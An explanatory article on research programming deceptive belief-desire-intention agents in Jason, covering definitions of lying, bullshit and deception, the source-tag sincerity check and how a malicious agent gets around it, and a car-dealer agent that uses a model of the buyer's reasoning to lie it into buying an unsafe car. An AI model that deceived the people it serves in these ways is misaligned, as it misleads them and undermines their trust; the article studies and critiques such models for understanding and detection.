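# Deceptive agents in belief-desire-intention and agent-oriented programming models

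## Agents programmed with beliefs, desires and intentions

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program whose behaviour comes from explicit stores of beliefs (statements it currently treats as true), desires (goals it should bring about) and intentions (plans it has committed to). Since the early 2000s, a fairly small group of researchers has used such programs to study deception. They give one agent a description of what another agent believes, add the goal that the other agent should end up with a false belief, and let the program work out what to say or do. Most of them work in multi-agent systems, the part of computer science that studies programs that act on their own and interact with one another. Interest in deception by machines goes back to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which one player tries to make the questioner identify the players wrongly. Turing asked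 what would happen if a machine took that player's part.

A programmer writes out the agent's beliefs and goals, so a reader of the program can point to the line that describes the false belief the agent tries to create. This is much harder when an agent's behaviour comes from a neural network's learned weights.

### From a theory of intention to an architecture

The model goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in the 1980s that intentions play a role that beliefs and desires cannot play alone. Someone who wants to visit her sister and also wants to finish a report has not yet decided what to do. Once she intends to take the Friday train, she stops constantly reconsidering whether to go, looks for a ticket, and turns down a dinner on Friday evening. Her intention settles what she will do, leads her to plan how to do it, and rules out conflicting options. Rao and Georgeff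 (1991) formalized many elements of this theory in logic and gave intention the same status as belief and desire.

Rao and Georgeff made their engineering argument a few years later, in *BDI Agents* (1995). Their example was OASIS, an air-traffic system then being tested at Sydney airport. Such a system estimates when each aircraft will arrive, puts the aircraft in order and instructs the pilots, while the wind keeps changing. No single reading shows the whole wind field, so the system has to store what it has learned so far, and this stored information makes up its beliefs. It may also have orders to land one aircraft at 19:00, another at 19:01 and to get the most out of the runway. These orders are its desires, and it may not be possible to satisfy them all together.

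Intentions are useful because deliberation takes time. A program that recalculates its best course of action after every change spends its time calculating, and its answer may be out of date by the time it finishes, but one that never reconsiders will sometimes carry out a plan that no longer makes sense. Rao and Georgeff's solution was to store the current decision separately, as an intention, and reconsider it only when something significant happens. They also distinguished agents by how readily they give up a commitment. A blindly committed agent rejects any change in its beliefs or desires that would conflict with the commitment, a single-minded agent can drop the commitment in response to changes in its beliefs, and an open-minded agent can drop it in response to changes in its beliefs or desires.

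A belief, in Rao and Georgeff's description, can be a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions, so these terms do not imply that an agent has an inner life. Their logic also reduces probabilities and payoffs to yes or no, so an agent either believes a proposition or does not. A deceptive agent built this way has no built-in means of representing how likely a hearer is to be deceived, and programmers who want such estimates have to add the numbers themselves.

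### Three lines of Jason

The full logics proved too complex for automatic proof and checking. As Rao (1996) observed, the systems that people actually built therefore treated beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures, and he proposed a language, AgentSpeak, with a formal account of how such a program runs. Jason extends AgentSpeak. It is an agent-oriented programming language, meaning that its basic units are agents with beliefs, goals, plans and messages, and much of the work on programmed deceivers uses it. The official Jason tutorial begins with an agent called Bob, whose whole program is this:

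```
happy(bob).
!say(hello).
+!say(X) : happy(bob) <- .print(X).
```

The first line is a belief that Bob is happy. The second line is a goal to say hello, marked as a goal by the exclamation mark. The third line is a plan with three parts. The triggering event, before the colon, is the arrival of a new goal to say something, where the capital X stands for whatever is to be said. The context, between the colon and the arrow, is a condition that must follow from Bob's beliefs before he can use the plan. The body, after the arrow, contains the actions that should achieve the goal.

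Jason runs such a program in a loop. On each pass, it reads the agent's perceptions and messages, updates the belief base (the list of statements the agent currently believes), and picks one waiting event. It then looks for a plan whose trigger matches the event and whose context holds, turns that plan into an intention, and carries out a step. For Bob, the event is the new goal to say hello. The plan matches when X stands for "hello", the context holds because the belief base contains `happy(bob)`, and the program prints the word. The intention then has no actions left, so it ends, and Bob waits for new events.

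The order of lines in an agent's program does not determine the order in which things happen. In the tutorial's second version, Bob starts with no beliefs or goals, only a plan to say hello when he comes to believe that he is happy. He does nothing until another agent, Alice, sends him a message that he is happy. Whoever controls the message therefore controls what Bob does next, and a deceiver can exploit this.

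Jason has strong negation, written with a tilde, so an agent can hold `happy(bob)`, `~happy(bob)` or neither, which correspond to true, false and unknown. Many logic programs have only a weaker "not", which means that the program cannot derive the statement and so doesn't distinguish false from unknown. An agent needs that distinction to tell a lie from a claim it knows nothing about.

The other feature is the source annotation, a tag that Jason automatically adds to every belief to record whether it came from perception, the agent itself, or another named agent. After Alice's message, Bob's belief base contains `happy(bob)[source(alice)]`. The tag doesn't show whether the statement is true, but a programmer can use it to guard against deception. In the tutorial, Bob reacts only to agents that he believes to be sincere. The tutorial then points out that a malicious agent can get around this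 by first telling Bob that it is sincere. The fix is to require that Bob himself be the source of the belief that the sender is sincere.

### The assumption of sincere speakers

Messages between agents are based on the philosophical theory of speech acts, which treats speaking as a kind of action. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), in their lecture notes on agents, split a speech act into a verb and a content. The content "the door is closed" is a report when paired with "inform" and a plea to close the door when paired with "request". In Jason, the verb determines how the receiving program handles the content. By default, `tell` adds the content to the receiver's belief base, and `untell` removes only the copy tagged with that sender.

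Someone has to say what each verb means, and the standard answer defined it by the speaker's state of mind. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque supplied much of the groundwork. Airiau, in *BDI programming*, ranks their theory of intention with Rao and Georgeff's logics as the two seminal works of the field, and their analysis of communication works out what an utterance achieves on the assumption that speakers are sincere. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body known as FIPA, wrote the same assumption into its message language. In the library of message types that FIPA (2002) issued, accepting a proposal is a way of informing the other agent of one's intention. When agent $i$ sends such a message to agent $j$ with the content $\alpha$, this precondition applies:

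$$B_i\,\alpha \;\wedge\; \neg B_i(\mathit{Bif}_j\,\alpha \vee \mathit{Uif}_j\,\alpha)$$

The formula means that $i$ believes $\alpha$ and does not believe that $j$ already has a view on $\alpha$, firm or tentative. The intended effect is $B_j\,\alpha$, meaning that $j$ comes to believe $\alpha$. FIPA made these definitions binding on any agent that implements the message type. Under the standard, an agent that says it accepts an offer when it has no such intention has misused the message.

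This precondition was reasonable for FIPA's library, which was meant to let agents from different developers work together. A message is most useful if the receiver can take it as a report of what the sender believes. But the receiver can't inspect the sender's belief base, so the precondition constrains only agents whose programmers respect it. Jason does not enforce it. In the tutorial, Alice is a newly created agent with no belief about Bob's happiness, but Jason still delivers her message.

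Research on deceptive agents drops the sincerity rule for speakers but usually keeps a matching rule for hearers. Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, call theirs the Trust Rule, under which an agent believes what another agent tells it. A deceiver in their model uses this rule to predict the effect of its words, although the hearer may later decide to distrust the answer. Without either rule, speech would have no predictable effect, and a deceiver could not plan what to say.

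### Lies, bullshit and deception

Programmers in this field use the words "lie", "bullshit" and "deception" more strictly than people do in everyday speech. *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages* (Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues, 2018) brought the three concepts together for languages such as Jason, and *The Triangles of Dishonesty* (Sarkadi and Lewis, 2024) still used the same set. The running example in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) is an estate agent showing a customer round a flat, who can commit all three.

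An agent lies when it tells another agent something it believes to be false. The estate agent lies when he claims more than ten years in the business, knowing that he has just started. Whether the statement is actually true does not matter, so if he wrongly believes that the flat was recently renovated and says so, he is mistaken but has not lied. Heidenreich, following the philosophers, adds that a liar must intend the hearer to believe the statement, since otherwise an absurd price quoted as a joke would count as a lie. The simplest formal definitions omit this requirement.

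Bullshit, a term taken from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is an assertion that the speaker believes to be neither true nor false. The estate agent bullshits when he says that previous tenants were satisfied, though he never knew them. Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, traced the difference between lying and bullshitting to incentives. A financial adviser who earns commission has a reason to lie or mislead, because he gains if the client believes that a particular product is the best. An adviser paid by the hour lacks that bias but has a reason to bullshit, because he gains by seeming knowledgeable about everything, including matters he has not researched.

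Deception is intentionally making another agent believe something that the deceiver believes is false, to achieve a further goal. The deceiver can do this without saying anything false. For example, an estate agent truthfully remarks that a wooden floor shines beautifully because he wants the customer to conclude that it is of high quality, which he does not believe.

Definitions of this third term vary. Caminada reserved it for cases like the shining floor, in which true statements lead the hearer to a wrong inference. Such deception works because people draw conclusions that further information would overturn. A speaker who says that Tweety is a bird, but not that Tweety is a penguin, leads the hearer to infer that Tweety flies. Heidenreich counts an act as deception only if it succeeds. Sarkadi and colleagues emphasize the intention and the ulterior goal, treat success as a separate matter,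 and allow the deceiver to lie or tell the truth. Their definition suits programmers best, because they can write the intention into the agent, while success depends on the hearer.

Under these definitions, an agent can lie by consulting only its own belief base and sending the opposite of what it finds, but to deceive, it has to predict what another agent will conclude. That prediction requires a theory of mind, which is a model of what the other agent believes, wants and would infer.

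Psychology offers two competing accounts of how people work out what others think. According to theory-theory, they hold something like a theory of the other person, a set of statements about what that person thinks. According to simulation theory, they put themselves in the other person's place and reason from there. Sarkadi and colleagues use both. Their agent stores beliefs about another agent's beliefs, as in theory-theory, and derives new ones through simulation, by supposing that the other agent has just learned something.

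Suppose the estate agent were a program. Its theory-theory would contain a rule that the customer takes a shining floor for a good one. To simulate the customer, it would add "the floor shines" to its copy of the customer's beliefs and check whether "the floor is good" follows. It does, so the program would choose to tell the customer that the floor shines. The prediction depends on the stored rule, so it would fail for a carpenter, who wouldn't judge a floor by its shine.

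### Why anyone builds such agents

The most obvious motive for modelling deception is defensive. In *Deception*, a short research plan from 2018, Sarkadi argued that machines might come to have reasons to deceive, and that people who understand this reasoning are more likely to detect and prevent deception. He added that a complete theory of communication must include deception, and that an AI meant to emulate human thought would have to be capable of it. He also wanted tools for intelligence analysts, who have to guess what an adversary knows and intends and could practise on a program that simulates one. Other researchers have studied deception as a teaching tool or as a way to improve teamwork in search and rescue.

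Sarkadi chose BDI agents to study deception because he thought behaviour alone reveals too little. For example, someone who hates tea might drink it daily in front of a friend so that the friend will believe they like it. The friend's conclusion would be rational given the evidence but wrong, and only access to the tea drinker's intention would correct it. This is a good reason to study deception in programs whose intentions are recorded, but a weaker reason to expect the work to produce a detector, because a detector facing a real opponent would, like the friend, see only behaviour.

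Some researchers argue that deception by machines could be good for people. Experiments have found that bots were better at getting humans to cooperate when they did not disclose that they were bots. In *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023) studied whether a sample of Americans would accept such machines. Of the 810 people they recruited through Amazon's crowdworking site, 424 passed the attention checks and finished. Each read five short stories in which the deceiver was a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer, or a spokesperson for a drug company or a government. The deceiver was a human in half the conditions and a machine in the other half. The deception targeted someone else for the participant's benefit, targeted the participant for someone else's benefit, or involved only third parties. Participants then rated the conduct on scales from 0 to 10.

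It made almost no difference whether the deceiver was a machine. The estimated effect on moral permissibility was 0.02 of a point, with a standard error of 0.18, and the effects on trust and on willingness to acquire the deceiver's services were just as close to zero. With errors of that size, a gap in permissibility of more than about four-tenths of a point in either direction is unlikely. This indicates that these participants judged machines much as they judged people in the same jobs, but it doesn't show that they approved of deceptive machines. The title also overstates what happens in at least one of the stories. The marketing machine misleads with true statements, profiting from shoppers who think that a quarter is more than a third, and people may judge an outright lie more harshly.

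Participants may not have read the stories closely. Oddly, whether they were the beneficiary of the deception or its victim had no significant effect on any rating. People who rated themselves as more religious gave higher scores on every measure, including both approval and blame. The paper discusses this as a finding about religion, but a habit of moving every slider to the right would produce the same pattern. The paper also reports that conservatives trusted deceivers more, but its regression table does not support this. The sample was not representative of the United States, and none of the stories had a malicious motive.

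One difference between humans and machines was that participants held the beneficiary about half a point less responsible when a machine had done the deceiving (0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.91). Sarkadi and colleagues connect this with the fact that the machine was designed for its job, whereas a human could have taken a different one. A simpler explanation may be that the questionnaire gave only the participants who read about machines a developer to blame as well.

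## How a programmed agent models a hearer and lies to it

To mislead a customer, a program needs a model of what the customer believes. Jason has no special store for such a model, so in 2018 Panisson and colleagues wrote the other agent's beliefs into the deceiver's own belief base as ordinary facts. In their small example, a car dealer leads a buyer to choose an unsafe Renault.

### A buyer's mind as a list of facts

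The program uses three predicates, which are names for relations that a program can store facts about. `believes(ag,p)` means that agent `ag` believes `p`, and `desires(ag,p)` means that `ag` wants `p`. `inference(c,p)` stands for a step of reasoning from a premise `p` to a conclusion `c`, with the conclusion written first. Placed inside `believes`, it describes how another agent reasons. A dealer could use it to store the fact that the buyer would decide to buy any car it took to be safe:

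```
believes(buyer, inference(buy(X), safe(X))).
```

The dealer does not have to agree with the inference. It only has to hold that the buyer would make it.

Jason attaches no meaning to the word `believes`. If a programmer replaced it everywhere with a nonsense word, the program would run exactly as before. What turns these facts into a model of a mind is the set of rules that use them, and the most important rule derives what the other agent would conclude. In the notation of Sarkadi and colleagues, it reads:

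```
believes(Ag,C) :- believes(Ag,inference(C,P)) & believes(Ag,P).
```

The sign `:-` means "holds if", so the rule means that an agent believes `C` if it is prepared to infer `C` from `P` and it believes `P`. Suppose the dealer adds the fact `believes(buyer, safe(renault))`. Jason matches `X` with `renault`, and the dealer can derive `believes(buyer, buy(renault))`, which nobody wrote into the program. The rule also applies to its own results, so the dealer can follow a longer chain, for example from new brakes to a safe car and then to a purchase.

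The agent applies ordinary logical inference to its model of the buyer, which makes the modelled buyer a better reasoner than most people. The modelled buyer draws every conclusion that its stored inferences allow and never forgets a premise. A real buyer may hear that a car is safe and fail to connect this with the decision whether to buy it.

### What each message changes

The programmer can't supply every fact about another agent in advance, so an agent has to learn some of them from conversation. *On the Formal Semantics of Theory of Mind in Agent Communication* (2018), a companion paper by the same five researchers, defines how. Every message changes the belief bases of both the sender and the receiver, because each learns something from it. The table shows these changes for a message with content `p`, leaving out the degrees of certainty. The dealer program needs `tell`, `ask` and `response`.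 A `response` answers a question and works like `tell`. The companion paper also covers `achieve`, a request to bring something about.

| Message | The sender adds | The receiver adds |
|---|---|---|
| `tell` or `response` | `believes(receiver,p)` | `p`, tagged with the sender's name, and `believes(sender,p)` |
| `ask` | `believes(receiver, desires(sender,p))` | `desires(sender,p)` |
| `achieve` | `desires(receiver,p)` | `desires(sender,p)` |

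A receiver that adds `believes(sender,p)` relies on the sender's sincerity. With Jason's source tags, a programmer needs only one rule to infer that an agent believes whatever the belief base records it as having said. A buyer that applies this rule to the dealer's lie ends up falsely believing both that the car is safe and that the dealer thinks so.

Each addition also creates an event, so a programmer can write plans that react to changes in an agent's model of another agent's mind. In the companion paper's running example, a professor, John, asks his students whether they like paper seminars. Each student's program records that John wants to know, which triggers a plan that sends him an answer. When Alice replies that she does, John records that she likes them, and Alice records that John now believes this. John can later use his record to assign work. A customer's question could trigger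 a dealer's plan in the same way.

The companion paper's main formal claim is that agents with such models reach shared beliefs in fewer messages. Under the older definition, an agent counts a belief as shared only when it holds the belief itself and has also been told it by the other agent, so the two agents need at least two messages, one in each direction. Under the new definition, an agent counts a belief as shared when it holds the belief and its model records that the other agent holds it too. The sender adds that record as it sends its first `tell`, so one message is enough. Most of this reduction comes from the change of definition, because the sender no longer waits for confirmation. The result assumes cooperative agents that trust each other and a network that never loses a message, and under those conditions the confirmation would add nothing.

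Under the new definition, a liar and its hearer disagree about which beliefs they share. After the dealer's lie, the buyer holds `safe(renault)` and `believes(dealer, safe(renault))`, so it counts the car's safety as a shared belief. The dealer does not, because it holds the opposite belief. The buyer cannot detect this mismatch from its own belief base.

### Two kinds of not knowing

Before lying about the Renault's safety, the dealer needs to know whether the buyer already has an opinion on it. The dealer may know that the buyer has no opinion, or may not know what the buyer thinks. Lying is much riskier in the second case, because the buyer may have read a crash report.

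Sarkadi and colleagues keep the situations apart with Jason's strong negation (the tilde) and its weaker `not`:

```
ignorant_about(Ag,P) :- ~believes(Ag,P) & ~believes(Ag,~P).

ignorant_about(believes(Ag,P)) :-
    not believes(Ag,P) & not ~believes(Ag,P).
```

The upper rule applies when the dealer has positive grounds for concluding that the buyer believes neither `P` nor its opposite. The lower one applies when the dealer's belief base contains nothing on whether the buyer believes `P`. A newly created dealer with an empty belief base is therefore ignorant of every buyer's beliefs under the lower rule, but it cannot derive that any buyer lacks a view, because that requires two stored facts about the buyer. The researchers add a similar rule for the agent's own ignorance, which holds when the agent can derive neither a statement nor its opposite, as is the case for a bullshitter.

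In the 2019 model, the deceiver gives a deceptive answer only if it believes that the hearer has no view on the question. The obvious evidence for this is that the hearer asked, but examiners, police officers and wary car buyers sometimes ask questions they already know the answer to. Suppose the buyer has read the crash report. By default, Jason does not remove a belief when its opposite arrives, so the buyer would end up holding both `~safe(renault)` from the report and `safe(renault)` from the dealer. The buyer's next action would depend on how its programmer had told it to handle contradictions, which the dealer's model does not include.

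### The dealer sells the Renault

The dealer in the 2018 program has facts about three cars, a Ford, a BMW and a Renault. It believes that the Renault is not safe, and it has no belief about whether the Renault is fast. The buyer wants a car that is both safe and fast, and the dealer knows this. Because the purchase depends on two premises, the general inference rule needs a version that checks both. The following lines restate the dealer's side of the example:

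```
~safe(renault).
believes(buyer, buy(X)) :-
    believes(buyer, safe(X)) & believes(buyer, fast(X)).
```

The belief base contains neither `fast(renault)` nor `~fast(renault)`, which matters as much as the line about safety. The sale then proceeds as follows.

| Event | The dealer's own view | The dealer's model of the buyer | The buyer's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | The Renault is not safe; speed unknown | Would buy a car that is safe and fast | Would buy a car that is safe and fast |
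| The dealer answers that the Renault is safe | Unchanged, so this is a lie | Believes that the Renault is safe | The Renault is safe |
| The dealer answers that the Renault is fast | Unchanged, so this is bullshit | Believes that the Renault is safe and fast | The Renault is safe and fast |
| The buyer puts the answers together | Unchanged | Will decide to buy the Renault | Decides to buy the Renault |

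The dealer supplies two premises without recommending the car, and the buyer reaches the decision alone. An honest dealer with the same belief base would have answered that the Renault is not safe and that the dealer did not know about its speed. The 2019 version of the model allows both answers, since a truthful agent can reply `p`, reply not-`p`, or report that it does not know.

The example works because the dealer's copy of the buyer's reasoning matches the buyer's actual reasoning, and the same programmers wrote both. If the real buyer also cared about the price, the dealer would still conclude that a sale was certain, and it could learn otherwise only from a message. The example therefore shows that Jason can represent and run this kind of deception, but it does not test whether a dealer could deceive a buyer whose reasoning it had to discover for itself.

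A year later, Sarkadi and colleagues, including all five researchers behind the 2018 agent, made a related criticism. They wrote that the agent works under complete certainty and does not use mental simulation to find the best deceptive act. It can derive what follows once the buyer believes the Renault to be safe, but it does not work out beforehand what the buyer would conclude from each possible answer. The plans that the programmer wrote therefore determine which answer it gives. The 2019 model adds a rule for reasoning backwards from the belief that the deceiver wants the hearer to reach to the premise that would produce it. The deceiver can apply the rule without recording that the hearer believes the premise, because at that stage it only supposes that the hearer does.

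### Lie, bullshit and deception compared

For lies and bullshit, the 2018 program follows formulas that Martin Caminada had proposed some years earlier. A lie, in Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and BS*, is

$$\mathit{utters}_A(p) \wedge K_A(\neg p)$$

which means that agent $A$ utters $p$ while knowing that $p$ is false. Bullshit is

$$\mathit{utters}_A(p) \wedge \neg K_A(p) \wedge \neg K_A(\neg p)$$

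so that $A$ utters $p$ while knowing neither $p$ nor its opposite. Caminada used a standard logic of knowledge in which anything an agent knows is true. Taken literally, his formula means that nobody can lie by accidentally telling the truth. A Jason agent has beliefs instead of knowledge, so this restriction falls away.

Panisson and colleagues gave separate conditions for each kind of dishonesty. Put side by side, they look like this:

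| | Lie | Bullshit | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker's view of the statement `p` | Believes that `p` is false | Has no belief either way | Believes that `p` is false |
| What the speaker must know about the hearer | Nothing | Nothing | That the hearer would infer `c` from `p` |
| What the speaker wants | No condition | No condition | That the hearer believes `c` |
| The speaker's view of the conclusion `c` | Does not apply | Does not apply | No condition |
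| In the example | "The Renault is safe" | "The Renault is fast" | Calling the Renault safe so that the buyer will decide to buy it |

These conditions define deception as a lie with a predicted consequence, which is too narrow because it excludes misleading truths like the estate agent's remark about the shining floor. A dealer that believes the Renault is unsafe because its frame is cracked could similarly mislead a buyer into inferring that the car is safe by truthfully mentioning its new brakes. The conditions also exclude a dealer that knows nothing about the Renault's safety or speed but vouches for both to make a sale.

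The program could carry out the brakes deception with its existing general rule and one more stored inference, from new brakes to a safe car. Logicians also already had ways to describe such cases. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (2015) had given withheld information and half-truths their own formal definitions, alongside lies and bullshit, and examined how each relates to deception.

The definition also has no condition on what the speaker thinks of the conclusion. Suppose the dealer believes the Ford is the right car for this buyer, but the buyer insists on something fast. The dealer knows the Ford is slow and says it is fast. This deceives the buyer about the car's speed but not about which car to buy, since the dealer does believe the buyer should choose the Ford. The 2018 conditions still treat the purchase as the object of the deception.

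This gap matters little as long as the speaker has to say something it believes false, because a successful lie then always leaves the hearer with at least one belief that the speaker rejects. It matters much more once the definition admits true statements. A dealer might truthfully call the Ford safe, expecting the buyer to choose it and agreeing with that choice. This honest sale differs from the case of the new brakes only in the dealer's own view of what the buyer ends up believing. A definition that doesn't require the speaker to believe its statement is false therefore has to require it to believe the hearer's conclusion is false.

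Sarkadi and colleagues made both changes, at least in their definitions. They let the deceiver tell the truth, and they require it to believe that the hearer's conclusion is false.

The formal rule by which their deceiver answers a question omits the repair. It requires that the hearer would infer the conclusion from the answer, that the hearer has no view on the question yet, and that the deceiver is confident enough to go ahead. It has no condition on whether the deceiver believes the answer or the conclusion, so the honest Ford dealer would satisfy it. The 2019 example is deceptive because of the beliefs that the researchers gave the dealer at the start. In that version the car is a BMW, and the dealer believes that safe cars are worth buying, that the BMW is not safe, and that the BMW is not worth buying. The last belief does not follow from the other two, since an unsafe car could be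 worth buying for some other reason, and the researchers list it separately. Adding a condition that the agent rejects the conclusion would bring the rule into line with the definition.

### A question stored as a wish

When the buyer asks whether the Renault is safe, the dealer stores `desires(buyer, safe(renault))`, which literally means that the buyer wants the Renault to be safe. The question shows only that the buyer wants to find out whether it is. The buyer in this example happens to want both, which hides the error. If a buyer asked whether a car was stolen, the dealer's belief base would record that the buyer wanted a stolen car. The table of messages above has a similar problem, because `ask` and `achieve` leave the receiver with identical records. The dealer could not tell from its stored desires whether the buyer had said "Is the car safe?" or "Make the car safe".

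A program that stores what the hearer would like to be true in the same form as what the hearer has not yet found out can confuse the two. This matters for a deceptive agent, which needs the first to flatter the hearer and the second to tell lies that exploit the hearer's ignorance.

The ambiguity also appears in another 2018 paper by the same five researchers, on uncertain models of other minds. Professor John asks his students which tasks they like, and they infer that he wants to know. Alice then asks John whether a seminar is scheduled, and he infers that she wants to do the seminar. He gives this belief a certainty of 0.7 and offers her the task. The same rule produces both inferences. John's guess is sensible for an eager student, but Alice might have asked because she hoped nothing was planned.

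Sarkadi and colleagues partly corrected this. In a footnote they suggest storing a question as `desires(a, believes(a,q))`, meaning that the agent wants to come to believe `q`. The desire is then about the agent's belief rather than the car, but it still favors one answer, since someone who wants to believe that a car is safe may not want to hear that it isn't. Their worked BMW example improves on this by having the buyer want either to believe that the car is safe or to believe that it is not.

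The footnote also gives a rule for inferring ignorance from a question, under which an agent that wants to believe `q` does not yet believe `q`. This establishes only one of the two facts that the ignorance rule requires. The dealer would still have to establish that the buyer does not already believe the opposite of `q`, but the buyer with the crash report does believe it.

### Believed as soon as it is sent

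The dealer adds `believes(buyer, safe(renault))` to its model when it sends the answer, regardless of how the buyer reacts. If the message gets lost, or the buyer has been warned about the dealer, the entry remains in the model and the dealer still uses the general rule to derive a sale from it.

In the rules of *On the Formal Semantics of Theory of Mind in Agent Communication*, the sender first calls a function that predicts whether the receiver will believe the message, then labels the prediction with how certain it is. The paper leaves the function to the programmer because it depends on the application, and its examples omit the labels.

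The paper on uncertain models supplies the numbers. Each time an agent sends a statement, it records that the receiver believes it and attaches the reliability of the communication channel. Each time an agent receives a statement, it records that the sender believes it and attaches its trust in the sender's honesty. If the agent has made $n$ such records of the same belief, and $\bar{v}$ is the average of the attached values, its certainty that the other agent holds the belief is

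$$P = \min(1,\ \bar{v} + \lambda n)$$

where $\lambda$ is a bonus for each repetition. In the paper's example, Bob tells Alice the definition of theory of mind. The channel has a reliability of 0.9, Alice trusts Bob to a degree of 0.8, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Bob says it twice. His certainty that Alice believes the definition comes to 0.9 + 0.2, which the formula caps at 1. Alice's certainty that Bob believes it comes to 0.8 + 0.2, which is also 1. The researchers wanted this behaviour, because theories of common knowledge hold that people who keep communicating grow surer of what the others think.

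The formula reaches certainty far too quickly. One message already gives Bob 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so he did not need to repeat himself, although the channel is supposed to be unreliable. If one message in ten goes missing and the losses are independent, the chance that at least one of two messages arrives is 1 − 0.1², or 0.99. The chance rises with each further message but never reaches 1.

Repetition provides some evidence that a message has arrived, but hardly any that the speaker is honest, because a liar can repeat a claim as easily as anyone else. With the same bonus, a hearer that starts with a trust of only 0.1 becomes completely certain after nine repetitions that the speaker believes what it is saying. The hearer might still doubt that the Renault is safe, but the dealer would have removed one good reason for doubt just by repeating the claim.

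Agents can use the numbers in their models to make decisions. John estimates how likely each student is to accept a task by multiplying his certainty that the student likes that kind of work by his certainty that the student knows each subject it requires. For writing a paper on two subjects, Ted scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 and Alice scores 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504, so John offers the paper to Ted. The gap is much smaller than any plausible error in the numbers. Multiplying them also treats liking a task and knowing its subject as unrelated, although students often know most about what they like. A dealer that chose its lies this way would face the same problems, with more at stake if it guessed wrong.

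In the 2019 model, the deceiver deals with uncertainty before it speaks, by estimating its chance of success partly from the hearer's trust. The hearer accepts the answer only if it trusts the deceiver enough, and otherwise stores the opposite. The model therefore no longer assumes that hearers believe whatever they are told. The rule for answering, as Sarkadi and colleagues print it, removes the question from the deceiver's inbox and puts the answer in its outbox, but does not change its model of the hearer. The dealer no longer records a belief that the buyer may not have formed, but the rule also gives it no way to find out afterwards whether the lie worked.

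Later programs still stored a model of another agent's mind as explicit facts. Panisson, Vieira and colleagues made theory of mind one of three components of the belief base in a framework for programming dialogues between agents. *Distributed Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, by da Silva, Rocha and colleagues, describes agents that can also share their models, so that one agent's model of a user can draw on what several others have observed. Reports from independent observers are better evidence than one speaker repeating itself, but they can also be lies, so the agent that receives them still has to decide how far to trust each sender.

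## Choosing a deceptive answer under uncertainty

A lie can fail because the hearer does not believe it, or because the hearer believes it but does not draw the conclusion the liar wants. The car dealer in the 2018 model did not account for either risk. In the model that Sarkadi and colleagues published in *AI Communications* in 2019, the deceiver tries out each possible answer on its model of the hearer and estimates how likely that answer is to succeed. It gives a deceptive answer only if the estimate reaches a fixed threshold.

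### What the model borrows from research on human deception

Sarkadi and colleagues built the model from parts of two theories about how people deceive one another. One of them, Interpersonal Deception Theory (IDT), deals with conversations, in which deceiver and hearer react to each other. *Interpersonal Deception Theory* (Buller and Burgoon, 1996) sets out 18 general propositions from which researchers can derive testable hypotheses. According to the summary of IDT in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* (Sarkadi, 2024), deceiving puts a cognitive load on the deceiver, who under a heavier load lets slip more cues that contradict the message, known as leakage. Skilled communicators cope better with the load and leak less. According to the textbook *A First Look at Communication*, in its *Theory Abstracts*, hearers usually miss the cues because they tend to believe what they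 hear, and a deceiver who notices doubt can adjust.

The 2019 model keeps trust and skill from this theory, but narrows skill to how well the deceiver can read the hearer's trust. It leaves out cognitive load and leakage, though Sarkadi and colleagues list load as future work. The deceiver also cannot adjust to a doubtful hearer, because the conversation is only one question and one answer.

The other source, *Information Manipulation Theory 2* (IMT2; McCornack, Morrison and colleagues, 2014), treats deception as a kind of problem solving in which a speaker covertly manipulates information to find something quick, efficient and workable to say. Its 11 propositions cover the speaker's intentions, cognitive load and the conditions under which people manipulate information in different ways.

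The model takes two processes from IMT2, which go back to the Mannheim School's psychological models of speech. In *pars pro toto*, "the part for the whole", a speaker selects the few pieces of information that will convey the whole meaning in context. In *totum ex parte*, "the whole from the part", the hearer works out the whole meaning from those pieces. For example, when the estate agent mentions a shining floor, the customer concludes that the floor is a good one. People use both processes in honest conversation too, but Sarkadi and colleagues use *pars pro toto* more narrowly, for choosing an answer that will deceive the hearer.

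The two theories differ on effort. In IDT, the deceiver's cognitive load helps determine whether the deception succeeds, whereas IMT2, as Sarkadi reports, includes the argument that lying and telling the truth are equally demanding. Burgoon (2015) later took a middle position in *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?* She held that the evidence generally supports the view that deceiving is harder, but listed thirteen factors, including memory and motivation, that can weaken or even reverse the difference.

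The 2019 model avoids this dispute by leaving out cognitive load, although its deceivers do differ in how much work they do. Sarkadi suggested measuring a program's load by the number and complexity of the operations it performs. By that measure, a deceiver that considers lying and then tells the truth has about the same load as one that lies, because both simulate the hearer's response to every answer. An agent with no wish to deceive would only need to look up its own belief.

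Sarkadi and colleagues described the theories behind their 2019 model as solid, but the first formal empirical test of one of them, IMT2, appeared only in 2026. In *Mapping the Information Flow Within Deceptive Messages* (2026), Morrison and colleagues analysed deceptive messages collected at two institutions. As they had predicted, people most often deceived by saying something false, less often by being unclear, and least often by being irrelevant. People were also more likely to falsify a piece of information the more problematic it was in the context. These results support part of IMT2 but provide little evidence for the 2019 model, because its deceiver can only affirm or deny the statement it was asked about and cannot give an unclear or irrelevant answer.

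Neither theory explicitly mentions theory of mind, although Sarkadi argues that both assume it. The researchers therefore largely developed the deceiver's simulation of the hearer themselves, and the rest of the model depends on it.

### Three preconditions

Sarkadi and colleagues count an interaction as potentially deceptive only if it meets three preconditions. One, which they call the "known unknown", is that the hearer knows it lacks some piece of information, which gives it a reason to ask. They consider this a weak requirement, since a deceiver could volunteer information that the hearer never thought to seek.

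The "unknown unknown" precondition requires that the hearer is initially unaware of the belief that the deceiver wants it to reach. This is stronger than the model needs. A buyer who asks whether a BMW is safe has presumably thought about buying it, and the example still works as long as the buyer has not yet decided. The researchers include the precondition because a deceiver cannot cause a belief that the hearer already holds. A hearer that held the opposite belief would have to choose between the two, a problem the researchers leave for later work.

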